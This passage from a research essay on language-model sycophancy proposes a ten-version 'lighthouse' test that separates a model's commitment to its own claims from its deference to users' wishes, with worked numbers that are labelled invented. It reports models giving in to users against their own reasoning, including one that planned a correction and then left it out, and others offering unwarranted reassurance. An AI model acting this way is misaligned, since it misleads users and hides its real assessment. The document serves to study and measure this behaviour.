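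The best direct evidence comes from the written reasoning in *SPINE*. Tang and colleagues studied four models that show their reasoning and found that the correct position still appeared there in 50% to 89% of the cases they could examine where the model gave in, depending on the model and topic. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and planned a correction, but left the correction out of its reply. A model that had accepted the user's claim as evidence should not reason like this, but the reasoning doesn't establish that approval was the motive. In Bose's conformity test, a model also gave in after stating the right answer, but only when the prompt named the experiment.

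The results for emotional appeals support the same conclusion. The models' positions weakened on 44.3% of turns with an emotional appeal, compared with 20.0% for logical arguments and 21.6% for plain disagreement. But the simulated user chose its tactics as it went along, so it may have used emotional appeals when a model was already wavering. Some of the weakening may also have been sympathy, which *SPINE* didn't score separately.

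A user's wish tests deference more cleanly than a stated belief, since wanting an answer to be true is no evidence for it. In the weight-removal experiment, some users said only that they wanted a particular wrong answer to be true. Before any weights were removed, Llama gave the wanted answer on 57.7% of these questions and Qwen on 73.6%, at least as often as when the user claimed to believe the answer. Naming an option can by itself change a model's answer, but the wish and the stated belief both named one.

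Shapira and colleagues also prompted the models to consider whether a user's claim was correct before agreeing. This reduced Qwen's rate from 73.6% to 41.8% for wishes, but only from 51.3% to 48.3% for stated beliefs and from 72.1% to 70.1% when the user added an argument. In Llama, the rate fell to 4.3% for wishes, 21.8% for beliefs and 79.2% for arguments. If a single tendency to please the user caused all of these errors, the prompt should have reduced them more evenly.

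## How to test for commitment and user-pleasing separately

Most experiments on this topic vary either who made a claim or what the user wants to hear. A test that varies both independently can measure commitment and sycophancy in the same model, on the same questions.

### Ten versions of one conversation

An experimenter would start with several hundred factual questions that have documented answers, and ask the model each one many times in new conversations. The useful questions are those the model answers with a particular wrong answer in some runs but not in most. If it gave that answer every time, its training alone could explain why it kept the answer later. If it never did, the experimenter would have to insert the false claim, and a model may treat inserted text differently from its own.

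In the lighthouse example, one of the wrong replies gives 1871. The experimenter copies that reply word for word into nine conversations. In three, it stays in the model's turn. In another three, the user pastes it in as her own note, and in the last three as a note by a volunteer helping with the leaflet. The user then pastes in the harbour log, which gives 1884. Within each group of three, she says in one conversation that she hopes 1871 is right, in another that she hopes it is wrong, and in the third that she has no preference. Her last message asks for the year the lighthouse went into service. A tenth conversation, the clean context, contains only the question and the log page.

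The user should express a wish rather than a belief, and say "the earlier date" instead of repeating 1871, so that her message adds neither evidence for the date nor another mention of it. As an extra check, the experimenter could tell the model that the user won't see its reply, as Shapira and colleagues did.

To separate commitment from sycophancy, the test needs a claim the model made itself and a user who hopes that claim is wrong. If commitment drives the answer, the model should keep the date it gave, 1871. If sycophancy does, the model should drop it. When the user hopes the date is right, both explanations predict that the model will keep it.

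The volunteer's note is the better comparison for measuring ownership. A user who wrote the note herself presumably believed it, so she isn't neutral even when she says she has no preference. Her three versions can still show how much a model infers from her authorship. The version in which she hopes her own note is wrong resembles the retraction in Shnaidman's reset experiment.

### A worked example

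Suppose the model still gives 1871 in these shares of conversations. All the numbers are invented.

| Author of the claim | User hopes it is right | No preference | User hopes it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| The volunteer | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

In the clean context, the share is 0.10. If K(a, s) is the share for author a and stance s, the two effects are

ownership effect = K(model, s) − K(volunteer, s)

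stance effect = K(a, hopes it is right) − K(a, hopes it is wrong).

The ownership effect is 0.20 in every column and the stance effect is 0.50 in both rows, so this model favours its own claims, but the user's wishes affect it more. The 0.35 in the decisive version has three parts. The model would give 1871 in 0.10 of conversations without the claim in its context, the claim's presence adds 0.05, and the model's authorship of the claim adds the other 0.20.

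A test that used only the model's own claims and supportive users would give one score, 0.85, and show neither effect. Adding the volunteer's note would show the ownership effect but not the stance effect. Comparing supportive users with neutral ones would show only 0.15 of the stance effect, because this model responds more to opposition than to support.

Other researchers also compare opposite stances. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) has one user say that cats are better than dogs and another say the reverse. A model that agrees with both is sycophantic, while one that agrees with only the first may just prefer cats. *SWAY* (2026) divides how often the model takes a position when the user leans towards it by how often it does so when the user leans away. The sycophancy score is the logarithm of that ratio.

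In the invented figures, the user's stance changed both rates by 0.50, but the log ratios differ: log(0.85/0.35) ≈ 0.89 for the model's claims and log(0.65/0.15) ≈ 1.47 for the volunteer's (leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero). Measured by log ratio, the model would look much more sycophantic about the volunteer's claims. Researchers should therefore publish the rate for every version, not just a score.

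An ownership effect of 0.20 would show that the model keeps its own claims more often than the volunteer's after contrary evidence, but not that the evidence made it more attached to its claims, the effect Staw reported in people in 1976. To test for that, the experimenter could repeat all ten versions without the log page. If the ownership effect is larger with the log page than without it, the model resembles Staw's investors. If it is smaller, the model has only a mild preference for its own claims, which evidence weakens.

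### Counting what the model adds

Measuring amplification requires a longer conversation. After the log page, the user could make the same dozen requests in every version, such as asking for a photo caption or a paragraph for children. At several points, the experimenter makes a disposable copy of the conversation, as Chen did to measure a model's stance, and asks the model there to list what is known about the lighthouse's early years. This question is always the same, so a change in the answer can't come from a change in what the user asked for.

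A grader then counts the statements that neither the log page nor any reference source supports. Models also invent details when a conversation contains no false claim, so the experimenter has to subtract the growth in a clean conversation with the same requests. If U(t) is the average count after t requests,

amplification = [U(12) − U(0)] with the claim − [U(12) − U(0)] in the clean conversation.

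If the count rises from 1.0 to 4.0 with the claim and from 0.5 to 1.5 without it, amplification is 2.0 statements. It helps to keep a separate count of statements that defend the date, such as a claim that a fire explains the later year in the log. The Martingale Score would not detect an invented fire, because it measures only how predictably a model's confidence changes.

It gets harder to isolate the effect of who made a claim as the conversation goes on. Once the model has written a caption that gives 1871, the volunteer's claim also appears in the model's own turn. The experimenter can get around this by showing the model each finished transcript twice, once with the replies in its own turns and once with them attributed to another assistant whose job it is taking over.

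### Authorship, labels and position

Moving a claim from the model's turn to the user's message changes its position as well as its apparent author. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) came close to separating these effects. Ni had Qwen3.5-27B answer multiple-choice questions, then showed it its own reasoning and answer again, either as its previous turn or as another participant's solution quoted in the user's message. A further participant then backed a wrong option, with or without a persuasive false argument.

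Ni used questions that the model could answer only some of the time and looked at cases where its first answer was right. When the model saw no earlier solution, 27.6% of these answers ended up wrong after the bare claim and 40.2% after the argument. Seeing the solution reduced both effects about equally whether it was presented as the model's own or as another participant's. The reductions were 22.3 and 22.2 points, respectively, for the bare claim, and 16.3 and 15.8 points for the argument.

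The same text also made wrong answers harder to correct. Given a bare correct note, the model fixed 80.2% of its wrong first answers when it couldn't see its earlier solution, but only 23.3% when it could. Ni's result therefore looks like narrative lock-in with little or no ownership effect, although the data could not rule out an ownership effect of five points. Ni also didn't vary what the user wanted.

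Other studies found that the stated source of a text can by itself affect a model's answer. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, GPT-4o came to favour a planted position on a moral dilemma in 91% of trials when the prompt presented it as the model's own previous answer, compared with 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. In the five newer models, the gap between the rates for the model's own answer and another AI's was only 5 to 27 points. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models an argument against their answer. They changed their answer 7.1 points more often on average when the prompt attributed the argument to them in an earlier session. An ownership effect can therefore also make a model more likely to change its current answer, if the text it takes for its own contradicts that answer.

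*Beyond Sycophancy* then argued against the planted position. GPT-4o kept it in about 24% of cases, whichever author the prompt had named. This suggests that ownership affects whether a model adopts a claim but not whether it keeps it, though the comparison may be biased. The researchers counted only the trials in which GPT-4o had adopted the position, and these were a different set for each author. The positions it adopted from another AI may have been ones it found unusually convincing. The ten-version test avoids this problem by counting every conversation.

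Whether the model really generated the text may matter too. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rate work too favourably mainly when they produced it themselves, and that merely naming them as the author has little effect. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that some models can also recognise text that somebody else has put in their turn, or go back to their usual answer without mentioning it.

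G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, separated the effect of who wrote a text from the effect of where it appears. Llama 3.1 70B read its own and four other models' answers to the same 20 prompts, formatted as the assistant's turn, the user's turn or plain text. It was more certain about the next word when it had written the text itself, and also when the text was in the assistant's turn. The base model hardly distinguished its own text from other models'. In OLMo 3 32B, the effect of reading its own text first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and at that stage only in the assistant's turn. This suggests that ownership effects might also come from later training, although certainty about the next word is not the same as belief in a claim.

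The lighthouse test can separate the two factors in the same way. The experimenter would add a reply of similar length from another model that also gives 1871, then test each reply in both the model's turn and the user's message. If the model keeps the 1871 date whenever either reply is in its own turn, position is the cause. If it keeps the date only when it generated the reply, it must be responding to something in the text, such as style.

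Every version should present the claim, the log page and the wish in the same order, with filler to equalise the length, because order and length can both affect the error rate. In a separate experiment, Ni used questions that the model almost never got wrong. A bare wrong claim caused errors in 10.9% of cases when it came in the system message, before the question, and in 21.7% when it came after the answer options. A claim with a false argument caused more errors when it came before the question. Adding a paragraph of unrelated everyday sentences to the bare claim lowered errors by 4 to 7 points.

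The test needs a volunteer who doesn't seem like an expert. In Ni's study, naming a professor or the session's organiser as the author, instead of another participant, raised error rates by 10 to 25 points. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar, 2026) found that a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. If a historian had written the note, the model's tendency to defer to historians could cancel out its preference for its own claims.

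Kumar also found a pattern of internal activity linked to following sources. Removing it lowered compliance with sources by 65 to 80 points in three families of models, while removing the pattern linked to users had a far smaller effect on that compliance. This result is compatible with the partial overlap in weights that Shapira and colleagues found, and is another reason to measure deference to the user separately.

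### Claims that deserve belief

The lighthouse test has a weakness. Nobody can say exactly how much weight the model's first answer deserves against the log page, so some persistence may be reasonable. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, use tasks in which probability theory gives the right answer. In the simplest, a model sees 100 flips of a coin that may be biased, one per turn, and predicts the next flip each time. If every degree of bias was equally likely at the start, the right probability of heads after h heads in t flips is

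(h + 1) / (t + 2).

This task fits easily into the ten-version test. After 8 flips with 6 heads, the right estimate is 7/10, and the model, the user or the volunteer states it. Another 12 flips give 3 heads, which lowers the right estimate to 10/22, or about 0.45. All 20 flips are still in the conversation, so the earlier estimate adds no information and 0.45 is right in every version. A model that answers 0.60 has moved about 41% of the way to the right estimate. If it answers 0.60 after its own estimate but 0.50 after the volunteer's, reasonable trust in an earlier answer can't explain the difference.

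Samanta and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Their estimates usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. The clean context is still necessary because a small model may seem committed to an old estimate when it just updates too little. The smaller models also gave different estimates when all the flips came in one message, so every version must deliver the flips in the same way.

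Another BayesBench task shows why the user's wish should be explicit. Models judged who was at fault in 100 personal conflicts from an online forum. They read each story piece by piece, either as plain text or in conversation with a simulated version of the person who posted it. They were less likely to blame that person in conversation than from plain text. Whether the person defended their behaviour or blamed themselves made no clear difference to the final verdict.

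People who blame themselves often hope that someone will disagree, so that finding doesn't rule out sycophancy. The models gave such users unwarranted reassurance in 6% to 20% of their replies. The user's words alone don't show which verdict would have pleased them. The conversations also contained the models' own sympathetic replies, which may have influenced the verdict. Presenting those replies as another adviser's would show how much it mattered that the model had written them.

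### When keeping the story is the task

In fiction, sticking to earlier claims is usually correct. If the woman were writing a novel, the model could keep the 1871 date even if the harbour log contradicted it, and she might want the keeper to have drowned. She could also change the date whenever she liked, so dropping it at her request would not be sycophantic. The experimenter should therefore report fictional conversations separately and end each with two questions, one about the story and one about the real lighthouse. A model that answers 1871 for the novel and 1884 for the real lighthouse has kept to its story without committing to a false date.

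Models often fail to keep a story consistent even when that is their task. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces NCP-Bench, a set of 100 interactive stories based on film plots. The tested model narrates while a second model plays a character who tries to skip ahead or undo events. A third model checks every reply against the plot's rules, the character's last action and a growing list of established facts. The story ends at the first confirmed conflict.

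GPT-5.2 did best, but only 42% of its stories lasted 20 turns without a conflict. A small, constant 4% risk of a conflict per turn would be enough to produce about this result. Depending on the model, 40% to 68% of stories contradicted established facts. In one example, a character standing on a bridge was then in a doorway, with no mention of how he got there.

Deference to the player explains some of these failures. GPT-4o-mini lasted 46 turns on average when the player cooperated, compared with 22 when the player tried to break the story. It still contradicted a fact in 56% of stories with a cooperative player, down from 60%, and many of those errors look more like losing track than giving in. Narrative lock-in is therefore far from universal, since models can lose track of details they wrote themselves. In the lighthouse test, losing track of the date could be mistaken for open-mindedness.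 To rule this out, the experimenter should check that a model that abandons the 1871 date can still report who gave it.

### How many questions, and how to grade the answers

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models, and it works equally well for two versions of a conversation. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it becomes

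n = 7.85 · (ω² + 2σ²/k) / δ².

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, ω² is how much the true difference varies between questions, σ² is the random variation between replies to the same question, and k is the number of replies per question. Miller's illustrative values of 1/9 for ω² and 1/6 for σ² give these results:

| Difference to detect | Questions, with one reply each | Questions, with ten replies each |
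|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 88 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 1,396 | 454 |

About 90 questions would be enough to detect the ownership effect in the worked example. Real effects may be much smaller, since Ni could not rule out an effect of five points. A safer plan would be 454 questions, each asked in ten versions with ten replies per version, for a total of 45,400 replies. Testing whether the ownership effect changes with the user's stance would take roughly twice as many questions, because it compares two differences.

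The ten replies to each question are correlated, so the analysis has to group them by question. In a reading test where many questions shared a passage, Miller found that ignoring the groups understated the margin of error by a factor of three. The ten versions also allow 45 pairwise comparisons, and about two would look significant by chance even if nothing had an effect. The experimenter should therefore name the ownership and stance effects as the main comparisons in advance. The software library *evalci* (2026) can estimate sample sizes, handle grouped data and correct for multiple comparisons.

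A program can grade most answers to the lighthouse question, because the model only has to give a year. The program needs separate categories for replies that hedge, refuse or break off. Ni handled unfinished replies by recalculating each result twice, first counting them all against it and then all for it. A reply that sympathises with the user's hopes for 1871 but gives 1884 counts as dropping the claim.

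Counting unsupported statements needs human graders or another model, and a grader's mistakes can hide an effect. In an example from Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a model grader recognises 90% of the replies that meet a criterion and 70% of those that don't. If it graded the two versions with an opposing user in the worked example, it would report 0.51 instead of 0.35 and 0.39 instead of 0.15. The ownership effect would shrink from 0.20 to 0.12. When both of the grader's accuracy rates are known, the true share is

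(reported share + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1),

which restores 0.35 and 0.15. Estimating those rates requires replies that people have also graded. With this grader and a reported share of 0.30, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 such replies would narrow the uncertainty to a range of 0.10, even with unlimited replies to grade.

The correction works only if the grader is equally accurate in every version. Replies to an opposing user may contain more hedging and be harder to grade, so people should check a separate sample from each version without knowing which version each reply came from. Repeating the grading with a different model is also worthwhile. When Ma and colleagues had three models check GPT-4o-mini's stories, the models found broken plot rules in 26%, 32% and 41% of the stories. That 15-point spread is three times the ownership effect the larger test is meant to detect.
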